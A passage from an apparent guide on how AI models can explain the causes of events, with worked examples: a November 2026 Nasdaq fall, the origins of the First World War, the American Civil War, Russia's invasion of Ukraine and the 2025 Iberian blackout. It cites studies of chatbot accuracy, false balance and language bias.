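Timing is even less reliable when an assistant knows only when an article was published. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, studied 4.57 million articles on about 3,000 American shares. From five days before publication to the close of publication day, prices moved by an average of 0.58% in the direction of the news. Twenty trading days later, the average move had shrunk to 0.20%. Some of the early movement came from investors who had anticipated the news, but some of it led journalists to write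 the articles. More than half of the articles were follow-up coverage. With only first reports included, the average move around earnings news, up to and including publication day, shrank from 1.41% to 1.02%. So if an assistant finds a gloomy article published around the time a share price fell, the fall may have prompted the article.

### AI products that explain share prices

Some brokers, such as Robinhood in the United States, now use AI to explain price moves to their customers. According to Robinhood's *Cortex Digests methodology*, its system regularly writes short summaries for popular shares, funds and cryptocurrencies, and writes new ones when news breaks. The system draws on news services, research reports, live market data, analysts' ratings, the trading activity of Robinhood's own customers and technical indicators, such as the average price over the last 50 days. A version for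 a customer's whole portfolio may point out "factors that contributed" to the portfolio's recent movement.

That phrase makes a fairly modest causal claim, since it leaves room for other factors. Robinhood's "guardrails" check the summaries for factual consistency, style and compliance with regulations. Such a check could confirm that a company announced a lawsuit on Tuesday and that its shares fell, but not that the lawsuit caused the fall. Robinhood also warns that the summaries are not financial advice and that it doesn't guarantee their accuracy. This warning applies equally to every sentence, so customers can't use it to distinguish well-supported explanations from guesses.

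Several of the inputs are also unlikely causes. A 50-day average summarizes past prices, so a share drops below it because its price fell. Some traders sell when this happens, which can add to the fall, but the drop below the average alone is not evidence that they did.

An assistant should first check whether any of a share's move is specific to the company. Beta, one of Robinhood's indicators, would help with this. It measures how far a share typically moves when the market moves by 1%. If a share has a beta of 1.5 and the market falls by 2%, the share should fall by about 3%. If it actually fell by 3.2%, only 0.2 percentage points are specific to the company, and the answer should be about the market. An assistant that skips this check will search the company's news for the cause of a market-wide fall.

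### A model that matched news to price moves

*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tested how well language models can pick out the news behind a price change. It used prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. A contract's price roughly matches the probability traders give the event. For each daily price change, a model received the prices before and after and an average of about a dozen recent news articles. It then divided its confidence among the articles and a "no event" option.

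One contract was on whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates by 0.21 to 0.40 percentage points in December 2025. Its price rose from 69% to 84%, and the model gave a score of 0.95 to an article reporting that the bank would consider the pros and cons of an increase. The article may well have caused the price to rise, because it came out beforehand, concerned that decision, and made an increase in rates look more likely.

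Another contract was on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026. The contract's price fell from 32% to 22.5%, and the model gave a score of 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat. Flat trading hardly explains a sharp fall, and the fall later reversed. The model also repeatedly chose the same article as the cause of moves in other Ethereum contracts, whether their prices had risen or fallen. It seems to have chosen the article mainly because it was about Ethereum.

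An assistant can catch this mistake by asking whether it would have given the same explanation if the price had gone the other way. It could say "Investors reacted to uncertainty over interest rates" after either a rise or a fall, so that sentence doesn't explain either one.

The results also depended heavily on the model. A large model from Alibaba found a news cause for 11.9% of the price changes, while a smaller one from the same family found a cause for 47.8%. In more than a third of cases, one of the two models must have been wrong about whether there was a news cause, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often news moves these markets.

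The large model's choices did contain some information. Yu and colleagues used them to train a small model to forecast price changes. On the exchange Kalshi, the small model got the direction right 84.5% of the time for changes with an apparent news cause, compared with 71.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the researchers had picked out those changes using a model that had access to the outcome. Across all the Kalshi test cases, the small model's lead was only 58.9% to 56.4%. Yu and colleagues say the method doesn't prove causation. It also assumes that a single event caused each change, which is often untrue of moves in a whole stock market.

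### The Nasdaq's fall on 5 November 2026

On Thursday 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. Two days earlier, Democrats had won control of Congress and several important governorships in the midterm elections. Voters had also approved many local measures to slow the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

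Reporters gave different explanations that day. Compton's *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (2026) led with the election alone. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* combined high share prices with a possible slowdown in building data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) added worries about financing and whether spending on AI would pay off. The Associated Press' closing report, *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), described the election as "another challenge" on top of expensive borrowing and fears of a bubble.

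The election explanation has a problem with timing, because investors knew the main results by Wednesday and the market rose that day. Gioino (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, gained 3% on Wednesday, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. An assistant should therefore ask both why shares fell so far that week and why most of them fell on Thursday rather than Wednesday.

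The timing of Thursday's moves gives some clues to their cause. The first column of figures comes from EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Was Down 3.6% in 10:10 a.m. ET Snapshot* (2026) and the second from the Associated Press' midday report, *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The S&P 500 is an index of 500 large American companies.

| Index | 10.10 a.m. | About 1.46 p.m. | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
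| Nasdaq Composite | −3.6% | −5.2% | −5.5% |
| S&P 500 | −2.0% | −3.9% | −4.4% |
| Dow Jones | −0.9% | −3.1% | −3.4% |

Forty minutes after the market opened, about two thirds of the Nasdaq's fall had happened, but only about a quarter of the Dow's. Most shares were up for part of the morning. So the selling began with technology companies and then spread, and a good explanation has to start with them. According to the reports, the loss was there at the opening and grew through the morning, rather than coming suddenly after an announcement. That makes it hard to tie the fall to any one piece of news that day.

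A jump in interest rates is an unlikely trigger. It would have pushed up the yield on ten-year US government bonds, but the yield fell sharply on Thursday, to 4.83%, according to *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout* (Laidley, 2026). Expensive borrowing still belongs in the answer as a background condition. Rates had climbed in late summer, and companies that borrow heavily to build data centres had struggled ever since. One of them, CoreWeave, had lost at least half its value since the Nasdaq's record close on 6 October, mostly before the election.

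The largest falls suggest that the cause had to do with data centres. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an index of chip makers fell 12%, the chip maker AMD 17%, and three data centre operators more than 14% each. Amazon and Alphabet, which also own data centres but make a lot of money from other things, lost only 2.2% each. This pattern would fit investors thinking that governments would halt construction. It would also roughly fit a bursting bubble, because many of the shares that fell furthest had earlier risen furthest. AMD, for example, was still up more than 90% for the year after Thursday's fall.

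Wednesday's prices are better evidence for choosing between these two explanations. While the Dow rose by 3%, the power company Vistra fell by 14% and Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres, fell by 13%. The election explains why these shares dropped so sharply the day after the vote, which worry about a bubble alone doesn't, because investors had been worried for months. But the Nasdaq had already fallen by more than 500 points four times since mid-October, so technology shares could have had a bad day without an election. The election plausibly made this one much worse, but nobody can say by how much.

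It is less clear why the wider market didn't fall until Thursday. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, mentions two possible reasons. On Wednesday, Meta's president said that building data centres in the United States would be harder. On Thursday, the usually optimistic analyst Dan Ives predicted that growth in technology companies' investment would peak in 2027, instead of in 2028 or 2029. Both were reacting to the election, so their statements would be part of the election explanation, not alternatives to it. Gioino also mentions weak results from chip companies and the overnight fall in Asia, where South Korea's main index lost 5.3%. Weak results could explain why the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm each fell by about 11%, but they don't explain the falls in power companies well. The Asian fall came after Wednesday's drop in American AI shares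 and may only have spread that drop. It also doesn't explain why Asian investors sold.

Reports from a day like this can also contradict each other on simple facts. Gioino wrote that four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors were up, while Associated Press and Laidley reported that all 11 were down at midday. Gioino's figure may date from the morning, when most shares were still rising. An assistant should use closing figures if it can, and otherwise say what time its figures are from.

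A poor short answer would be:

> The Nasdaq plunged 5.5% today because Democrats won the midterms and investors fear tougher AI regulation.

This presents the likeliest trigger as the whole cause, and a reader who remembers Wednesday's rally will wonder why the fall took a day to arrive. "Various factors including politics, interest rates and valuations" would be just as poor, because it hides the fact that the evidence favours some of these over others. A better answer would be:

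> The Nasdaq fell 5.5% today, led by chip makers and companies that build AI data centres. The most likely trigger was Tuesday's elections, which raised the chance that states will pause data centre construction. Investors were already worried about high borrowing costs and high share prices. It isn't clear why the wider market rose yesterday and fell only today.

The first sentence of this answer is a matter of record. The second gives a trigger with some doubt, the third gives the background conditions, and the last describes what is still unexplained. The answer takes about twenty seconds to read.

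### An ordinary day

Most days need a much shorter answer. On 14 September 2026 the Nasdaq fell by 147 points, about half a percent, and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) linked the fall to company leaders' calls to slow AI development. Those calls may have had an effect, but falls of this size are common, and there is nearly always some bad news to link them to.

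If an index's daily moves follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1%, it will fall by 0.4% or more on about one day in three, so a 0.4% fall is no reason to conclude that something unusual was going on. A fall of 5.5% would almost never happen under the same assumptions, so on 5 November an assistant could safely draw that conclusion.

A small move can also result from larger ones that partly cancel out. If bad news from one industry took 1.2% off an index and good news from another added 0.8%, the index would fall by 0.4%. The bad news alone would have caused a fall three times as large, and a headline that mentioned only the bad news would leave out the gain that offset most of it. Trading can also move prices, for instance when a large fund has to sell shares to pay investors who are leaving.

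For a day like this, an assistant can say, "The index fell 0.4%, which is a normal daily move, and no single cause stands out." It can often add which companies pulled the index down, because the companies' contributions add up to the total move. A company that makes up 8% of an index and falls by 5% takes 0.4% off it. The user can then ask why that company fell, which is often easier to answer. Even on 5 November, when the whole market's move was so difficult to explain, it was fairly clear why shares in the marketing company AppLovin rose by 31%. It had just reported better results than analysts expected.

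## Explaining a war or another event that historians dispute

Historians still disagree about what caused the First World War, after more than a century of study. An assistant would answer poorly if it said only that they disagree, because they also agree about a great deal, and some popular explanations of famous events are wrong.

How an assistant presents a claim about a disputed event should depend on how far historians agree about it. Historians agree that the assassination in Sarajevo set off the crisis of July 1914, so an assistant can state that as fact. They disagree about how much German and Russian decisions each contributed to the First World War, so the assistant should describe the main views. Historians reject the claim that the American Civil War had little to do with slavery, because the evidence contradicts it, and an assistant should say so however many people believe the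 claim.

### A century of argument about 1914

Hardly anyone disputes the main sequence of events that led to the First World War. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. In early July Germany gave Austria-Hungary the "blank cheque", a promise of support against Serbia. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and its invasion of Belgium the next day brought Britain into the war.

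The argument over responsibility began at once, because each government wanted its people to believe they were fighting in self-defence. Governments published selections of their diplomatic papers, and some altered them. The French ambassador in St Petersburg, for example, had sent a telegram reporting only that Russia had ordered general mobilisation. The version France published added that Russia did so because Austria-Hungary had already mobilised, but Russia gave the order a day before Austria-Hungary did.

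Article 231 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles blamed the war on the "aggression" of Germany and its partners. In it, Germany accepted responsibility for the Allies' losses, which gave the Allies a legal basis for claiming reparations. The article didn't mention guilt, but many Germans took it as a verdict on who had caused the war. The German government paid for a research centre in Berlin to dispute that verdict, and published 40 volumes of diplomatic documents between 1922 and 1927.

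Historians abroad now had far more evidence, including secret papers that the Bolsheviks had released from Russian archives. The American historian Sidney Fay used this material in *The Origins of the World War* (1928) to argue that the Allies, especially Russia and Serbia, bore much of the responsibility. The new documents were mostly genuine, but Germany had published many of its own early because it wanted to dispute its blame for the war. Britain and France took longer to open their files.

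In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer returned the debate to Germany's responsibility for the war with *Griff nach der Weltmacht*, published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. He had found the September Programme in the government's files. This memorandum of 9 September 1914, authorised by the chancellor, proposed annexing territory, making Belgium a dependent state and expanding Germany's colonies in Africa. Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had wanted Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and had knowingly risked a much larger war. In a second book, published in 1969, he argued that they had been preparing for such a war since 1912.

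The memorandum dates from September, when Germany had been at war for more than five weeks and expected to defeat France soon. A government that had planned a war of conquest would probably draw up such a list, but so might one that had entered a war without planning it and was now winning. The memorandum is therefore strong evidence of what Germany's leaders wanted in September, but much weaker evidence of why they acted as they did in July. The diaries of Kurt Riezler, the aide who drafted it, seemed to provide the missing evidence when they were published in 1972. They describe the chancellor as taking a calculated risk, partly because he feared Russia's growing strength. But some historians have questioned whether Riezler wrote the surviving July entries at the time.

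Christopher Clark changed the debate mainly by asking a new question in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). The book starts in Belgrade in 1903, when army officers murdered the king of Serbia, and gives decisions in Belgrade, St Petersburg and Paris as much attention as those in Berlin. Clark also argued that, after the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s and the attacks of 11 September 2001, it was harder to read the old evidence as showing that the Sarajevo murders were a mere pretext or that Serbia was only a victim.

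Clark chose to ask how the war came about rather than why. In Clark's view, asking why leads historians to look for large, remote causes such as nationalism or the alliance system. As these causes accumulate, the war seems inevitable and the people who decided on it seem to have had no choice. Asking how keeps attention on the decisions and on moments when somebody could have decided differently. It also avoids the search for a culprit. *The Sleepwalkers*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, says Clark "eschews the blame game". Anderson, in *Pathbreakers High and Low*, praises the book's fairness in a field where many of the best scholars have been unable to set aside their national loyalties.

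As Clark accepts, though, an account of how a war came about still makes claims about why. For example, "Russia's mobilisation left Germany little time to negotiate" is both a step in the story and a causal claim. A long account made of such steps gives each cause a weight, if only through the number of pages it gets. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book welcomes Clark's failure to leave out the wider system, such as Europe's division into two blocs.

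Historians of Germany such as John Röhl and Annika Mombauer argue, more seriously, that spreading attention across every capital hides how unequal the evidence is. Berlin and Vienna decided on a war against Serbia more than three weeks before Russia mobilised, and Röhl thinks half a century of research since Fischer shows that Germany's leaders intended a larger war, or at least accepted one. Clark replies that other governments also took reckless risks. Both sides know about the blank cheque and the Russian mobilisation, so another account of the same events is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

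In *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, Mulligan (2016) writes that political concerns shaped this debate from the start and have faded as the war recedes. He adds that no agreement has lasted long, so an assistant shouldn't present the newest well-known book as the final word. It also shouldn't treat a set of supporting quotations as enough, because one can support virtually any view of the July crisis by choosing among the sources, as Clark wrote in the London Review of Books piece *The War That Ended Peace*.

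### What the disagreement is about

People who argue about 1914 are often disagreeing about different things.

| Kind of dispute | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Did Russia mobilise before Austria-Hungary did? | Documents |
| Weight | Did German support for Austria-Hungary matter more than Russian support for Serbia? | Judging what would have happened without each |
| Level of analysis | Was it the alliance system, or the choices of a few dozen men? | Often nothing needs settling, because both can be true |
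| Blame | Who ought to have acted differently? | Moral or legal standards, as well as the facts |

Historians have used archives to answer many of the questions of fact, including the one in the table. Disputes about the level of explanation often disappear once both sides say which alternative they are comparing the event with. But a historian who says the alliances left statesmen no real choice still disagrees with one who says they had several.

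Blame causes the most confusion. The title of *Guilt or Responsibility*, Mombauer's 2015 history of the debate over the origins of the First World War, distinguishes two ideas that people have treated as one. A historian could believe that the war would have stayed local if Russia hadn't mobilised, but still blame Germany on the grounds that Russia had good reason to protect Serbia. An assistant asked who was to blame should first say who did what, then explain which standard a verdict depends on.

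### Weighing a cause that operated only once

Disputes about how much each cause mattered are the hardest to settle, because the war happened only once. Philosophers have long argued about what could justify a causal claim about a single event.

Carl Hempel argued in *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942) that historians explain events the same way physicists do. In his example, a car radiator cracks on a cold night because it is full of water, the temperature falls below freezing, and water expands when it freezes. Anyone who knew these conditions and laws could have predicted the crack. Historians seldom state laws, so Hempel called most of their explanations "sketches" that further research would have to fill in.

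William Dray replied in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that the missing laws are either false or useless. Suppose a historian says that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. The law behind this explanation would be that rulers whose policies harm their country become unpopular, but that has exceptions. The historian can add conditions about wars, taxes and religious persecution until no exceptions remain, but by then the "law" may describe only Louis XIV. Dray thought historians often explain an action by showing why it made sense to the person who took it, given that person's beliefs and aims.

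Max Weber had proposed a more practical but-for test in 1906, which relies on general knowledge of how people behave. He discussed two shots fired in Berlin in March 1848, just before street fighting broke out. The city was so tense that another incident would probably have started the fighting soon after, so the shots made little difference to whether a revolution happened.

Franz Ferdinand had been one of the main opponents in Vienna of war with Serbia, so his assassination in Sarajevo provided a reason for war and also removed someone who might have prevented it. Few other incidents would have done both, which is a reason to doubt the view of many historians that any other Balkan quarrel could have started the war.

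If an assistant says that alliances turn local wars into general ones, Hempel's account suggests looking for exceptions, such as the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. Dray's suggests looking for what decision-makers wrote at the time about their reasons. Weber's test works best when the imagined change is small and its effects come quickly. Austria-Hungary sent an envoy to Berlin to ask for support before it acted, so it is reasonable to say that it would probably not have attacked Serbia if Germany had refused. Nobody can reliably say what Europe would have been like in 1914 if no country had formed an alliance since 1879.

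### Slavery and the American Civil War

An assistant should describe several views fairly when explaining why war broke out in 1914, but doing the same for the American Civil War would mislead people. Eleven Southern states left the United States in 1860 and 1861 to form the Confederacy. In a common but misleading account, they left over states' rights or tariffs, and slavery was a side issue.

South Carolina, Mississippi, Georgia and Texas each published a declaration of the causes of secession at the time, and all four are largely about slavery. Mississippi's convention wrote, "Our position is thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". South Carolina's convention complained that Northern states were refusing to return people who had escaped from slavery. This was a complaint against states' rights, since the Northern states were using their own laws to resist a federal one.

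Politicians don't always give their real reasons, but the order in which states seceded is also evidence of why they left. In the 1860 census, enslaved people made up between 30% and 57% of the population in the seven states that seceded before the fighting started. Their share was 25% to 33% in the four that seceded afterwards and 2% to 20% in the four slave states that stayed, and no free state seceded.

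The tariff explanation for secession doesn't fit the timing well. Import duties were low in 1860, and the much higher Morrill Tariff became law only in March 1861, after seven states had seceded. Georgia's declaration includes complaints about tariffs, but it describes them as a dispute the South had won in 1846.

Much of the states' rights explanation of the Civil War dates from after the Confederacy's defeat. In March 1861 the Confederate vice-president, Alexander Stephens, called slavery the immediate cause of secession. In an 1868 book, he presented the war as a struggle over the powers of the federal government. The earlier statement is better evidence because he did not yet have a lost war to defend when he made it.

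Historians still argue about whether politicians could have avoided the American Civil War, and about why so many men who owned no slaves fought for the Confederacy. Abraham Lincoln's government first went to war to preserve the Union, not to end slavery. That explains why the North fought, but not why the South seceded. An assistant can give both sides' reasons in one sentence: "Southern states seceded mainly to protect slavery, and the North went to war to stop them leaving." Adding "although some people believe it was about states' rights" without saying that the evidence is against this view would create false balance, because it would present the two explanations as equally supported when they aren't.

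### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is harder to explain than either of these wars because the Kremlin's files are closed. But some facts are settled. Russia attacked on President Vladimir Putin's orders, and Russian troops killed civilians in the town of Bucha. Russian officials have falsely claimed that the killings were staged. The dispute is about why Putin decided to invade.

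The political scientist John Mearsheimer has argued since 2014 that the main cause of the conflict was the West's effort to bring Ukraine into its camp, above all through NATO. NATO declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member. Mearsheimer argues that no great power accepts a rival military alliance on its border, and that Russian leaders had repeatedly warned that they would not accept NATO in Ukraine. In December 2021 Russia demanded a written guarantee against further expansion. He adds that Russia invaded with too few troops to occupy the whole country, and that the peace talks a few weeks later dealt largely with Ukrainian neutrality.

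Others put Russian aims and domestic politics first. Robert Person and Michael McFaul argued in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022) that a successful democracy in Ukraine threatened Putin's hold on power, because Russians might want the same. Many historians stress imperial ambition, and cite a July 2021 essay in which Putin called Russians and Ukrainians one people. People who hold these views point out that Ukraine was officially non-aligned when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and that in 2022 NATO had no plan to admit it soon. They also note that Russia reacted mildly when Finland joined in 2023, although Finland's entry more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia.

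Each side has replies. Mearsheimer counts the European Union's agreement with Ukraine, and Western support for the uprising of 2014, as part of the same threat, and Ukraine matters far more to Russia than Finland does. On the other side, Russia may have sent too few troops because it expected Ukraine to collapse. Its claimed annexation of four more regions in September 2022 fits a war for territory better than a war for neutrality, but the claim, like the German memorandum of 1914, came after the fighting had begun. The two accounts can also be combined, since a leader who thinks Ukraine is rightfully Russian will be especially alarmed to see it join a Western alliance. The dispute is therefore partly about how much weight to give each cause, and an assistant should describe both accounts in terms their supporters would accept.

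Neither account shows that the invasion was justified. If NATO's expansion influenced Putin's decision, that helps explain the decision, but it doesn't give Russia a legal right to attack. The United Nations Charter bans the use of force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. It is also a mistake to reject the NATO account because it sounds like an excuse, rather than because of evidence against it.

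Chatbots sometimes confuse causing an event with deserving blame for it. In July 2026, Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) put nine questions to five chatbots from different countries. Asked who was responsible for the war's continuation, France's Mistral named Russia "for escalating", Ukraine "for resisting" and Western countries for their military aid. The war might well have ended if Ukraine had stopped resisting, so its resistance passes the but-for test. But most people would not blame a country for prolonging a war by defending itself.

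Claude, from the American company Anthropic, did better on who was responsible for starting the war. It named Russia and Putin, mentioned the NATO argument, and added that provocation doesn't make an invasion lawful. But it called the NATO argument a minority view internationally and cited the position of legal and political bodies, which can judge whether the invasion was legal but are not authorities on what Putin was thinking.

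### How language models handle contested history

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, the largest test of this kind, which covers 500 contested events in 45 countries and regions. Each event comes with a factual account and a revisionist one, meaning here a distorted version that a government or political movement has promoted. The researchers turned every event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. They gave these to five small or medium-sized models, and three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account or the revisionist one.

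When requests were neutral, the share of answers the judges failed ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. Very few of the failed answers fully endorsed the false version. Most left out or softened the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict", or treated both versions as equally valid. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches failed most often, and fact checks least often. An assistant that has to explain a war in two sentences should therefore check that it hasn't cut the central fact to save space.

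When the models were pushed for the revisionist version, for instance with a request for a post defending a country against "false accusations", the failure rate rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. Someone who asks for such a post presumably knows it will be one-sided, so these figures show how readily the models write propaganda on request. They are weaker evidence of how the models answer a sincere question that contains a false assumption.

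The benchmark is also a limited test of explanations. No professional historian helped write the two accounts, and the judges mainly checked whether an answer described the event and its severity correctly. Where scholars debate the exact cause, the judges had to accept any plausible explanation that didn't support the false version. A model could therefore pass every item and still describe a dispute like the one over 1914 poorly.

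False balance may also be less of a problem in other subjects. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how models respond to users who doubt settled science and found that false balance was not the main way the models failed.

A test based on Poland's school-leaving history exam comes closer to causal questions. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the exams from 2023 to 2025. Every model scored at or above the 94th percentile of students, and the best averaged nearly 97%, compared with 44% for students. Six of the eight did noticeably worse on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 percentage points.

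Some of the essay questions contained a false or exaggerated claim that a good essay should dispute. One such claim, about how much a cause mattered, was that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the 17th century. Six of nine essays by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 supported such claims, compared with one of nine by Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under the official marking scheme, essays that supported the claims scored almost the same as those that disputed them, averaging 14.68 and 14.69 points out of 15.

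Nine essays are too few to rank the models, but the scores show that an essay's polish is a poor guide to whether its explanation is right. When someone asks "Why did wars with Turkey ruin Poland?", an assistant should check whether they did before explaining why. It could reply that those wars were one cause among several, then name the others.

Trzoss and colleagues also found that models often took historical sources at face value without checking who wrote them and when. A model that did this with the French telegram of 1914 would repeat the claim that Austria-Hungary mobilised first. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) found a related weakness in how models describe a historical murder. The models presented the past "as it actually was" and left out the interpretation that would help explain why the murder happened.

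### The same question in different languages

An assistant's account can also depend on the language of the question. In a study for the Policy Genome project, published in January 2026, Ihor Samokhodskyi asked six chatbots seven questions about Russia's war in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions dealt with well-documented facts that Russian propaganda disputes, such as who was responsible for the killings in Bucha.

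*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that the four Western chatbots answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda. China's DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used the Kremlin's terms in 29% of its Russian answers, for example calling the 2014 uprising in Kyiv a "coup". Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English. There were only seven questions in each language, so 29% is about two answers and 86% is about six. Seven questions are enough to show a large difference for Alice, but not to measure DeepSeek's precisely.

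Samokhodskyi also criticises the Western chatbots for false balance in 5% to 19% of cases. Nilsson-Julien's *Russia's war in Ukraine* reports that when asked who provoked the conflict, Grok replied that it "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI* quotes another, unnamed chatbot that asked the user to acknowledge both Russian actions and concerns about NATO's expansion.

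Grok's reply is bad because who attacked whom doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. The other case is less clear, because "Who provoked the conflict?" can mean either "who started it?", which has a plain answer, or "what led Russia to start it?", which is disputed. An assistant should first say that Russia invaded, then describe the dispute over its reasons. A test that marked down every mention of NATO would penalise models for reporting one side of a real debate.

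In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a subtler effect of language in a much larger test. They asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions in 12 languages and collected 75,896 answers. Only 4.6% of these named a single inventor as settled fact. But 85% of answers about the radio named the Russian physicist Alexander Popov when the question was in Russian, compared with 48% in other languages. Nearly all answers mentioned his rival Guglielmo Marconi, whatever the language. This matters even if every answer is accurate, because a reader who never hears of Popov can't know that anything is missing. An answer about a war could easily leave out a cause in the same way.

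In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) asked 13 models to judge 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. The models' answers were almost completely consistent across languages that Romania's wartime regime was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. They diverged on matters of national pride. For example, answers in Hungarian often differed from the rest on whether Transylvania had a Romanian majority in 1918. That is mostly a question of fact, so the answer shouldn't depend on the language.

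But some of the variation was noise. The researchers told the models to answer yes or no and not to say "it depends". When asked the same question four times in the same language, a model gave the same answer every time in only 75% to 81% of cases.

A lack of reputable news coverage may affect an assistant's answers as much as language does. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots in April 2025 with questions based on false Kremlin claims, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported the claims. References to a network of pro-Kremlin websites appeared almost entirely in answers about obscure claims that reputable news outlets hadn't covered. If an assistant finds only one kind of source for a claim about a war, it should tell the user.

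For a disputed event, an assistant can look for sources in the languages of all the main countries involved, then give the same account in whichever language the user writes. The wording and background can vary with the reader, but the facts and the weight given to each explanation should stay the same.

### An answer about 1914

A user who asks only "Why did the First World War start?" probably wants a short account of how the crisis became a general war, and may not know that historians disagree about it. An assistant could reply:

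> The trigger was the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and attacked it, after Germany had promised support. Russia mobilised to defend Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and its ally France, and invaded Belgium, which brought in Britain. Rival alliances and war plans that depended on speed helped the conflict spread. Historians agree on these events but not on who bears most responsibility. Many emphasise Germany and Austria-Hungary, which knowingly risked a wider war. Others, including Christopher Clark, also stress decisions made in Russia, France and Serbia. Few now blame one country alone. Historians also disagree about whether a general war would have come anyway.

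## Explaining an event that is still under investigation

People often ask why a power cut happened before the power is back, and the best available answer may change several times before investigators finish. This happened with the power cut of 28 April 2025, which blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal and took investigators almost eleven months to explain.

### The Iberian power cut, from the first day to the final report

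The power failed at 12.33 p.m. Spanish time. That evening, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said that 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60% of what Spain was using, had dropped off the grid within five seconds (Government of Spain, *Pedro Sánchez announces*, 2025). Specialists didn't yet know why, and he hadn't ruled out any cause.

*Iberian Peninsula blackout sparks spread of false theories online* (Jones, 2025) describes claims that a Russian, Moroccan or North Korean cyberattack caused the blackout. Reuters, CNN and the Guardian all reported that the Portuguese grid operator, REN, had blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon". REN said the next day that it had never issued that statement, and Reuters withdrew its story in *Alerts and story on Portugal operator REN withdrawn* (2025). An assistant that treated these reports as three independent sources would have been wrong, because all three relied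 on the same false statement. It could have checked them that day against REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), dated 28 April, which mentions only that the company was analysing possible causes.

On 29 April Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, ruled out a cyberattack, but Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had not yet done so, according to Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack*. The company described two losses of generation within a second and a half but did not confirm what caused them. Although it turned out to be right about the cyberattack, an assistant answering at the time should have reported both positions, because the company had been investigating for only a day and its own systems were among the possible targets.

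The Government of Spain (2025) presented its own report on 17 June. More than 75 people had looked for signs of a cyberattack and found no evidence that one caused the blackout. The government blamed high voltage. Power plants can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Shortly after noon on the day of the blackout, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. Operators calmed the swings, partly by reducing exports to France, but this raised the voltage. Plants then disconnected to protect themselves from the high voltage. Many of them had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and made more disconnections likely.

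The main dispute was over why so little was holding the voltage down. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional plants to help control it, but the owner of one reported the evening before that it would be unavailable, and Red Eléctrica decided not to replace it for the middle of the day. The government said that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few plants, the scheduled plants had not done their job, or both. A day later, in *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica defended its planning and blamed the plants, some for failing to absorb enough reactive power and others for disconnecting when the voltage was still within the permitted range. Both Red Eléctrica and the plants' owners had a stake in the answer. By then, an assistant could have stated as fact that high voltage had caused a chain of disconnections, but not who was at fault.

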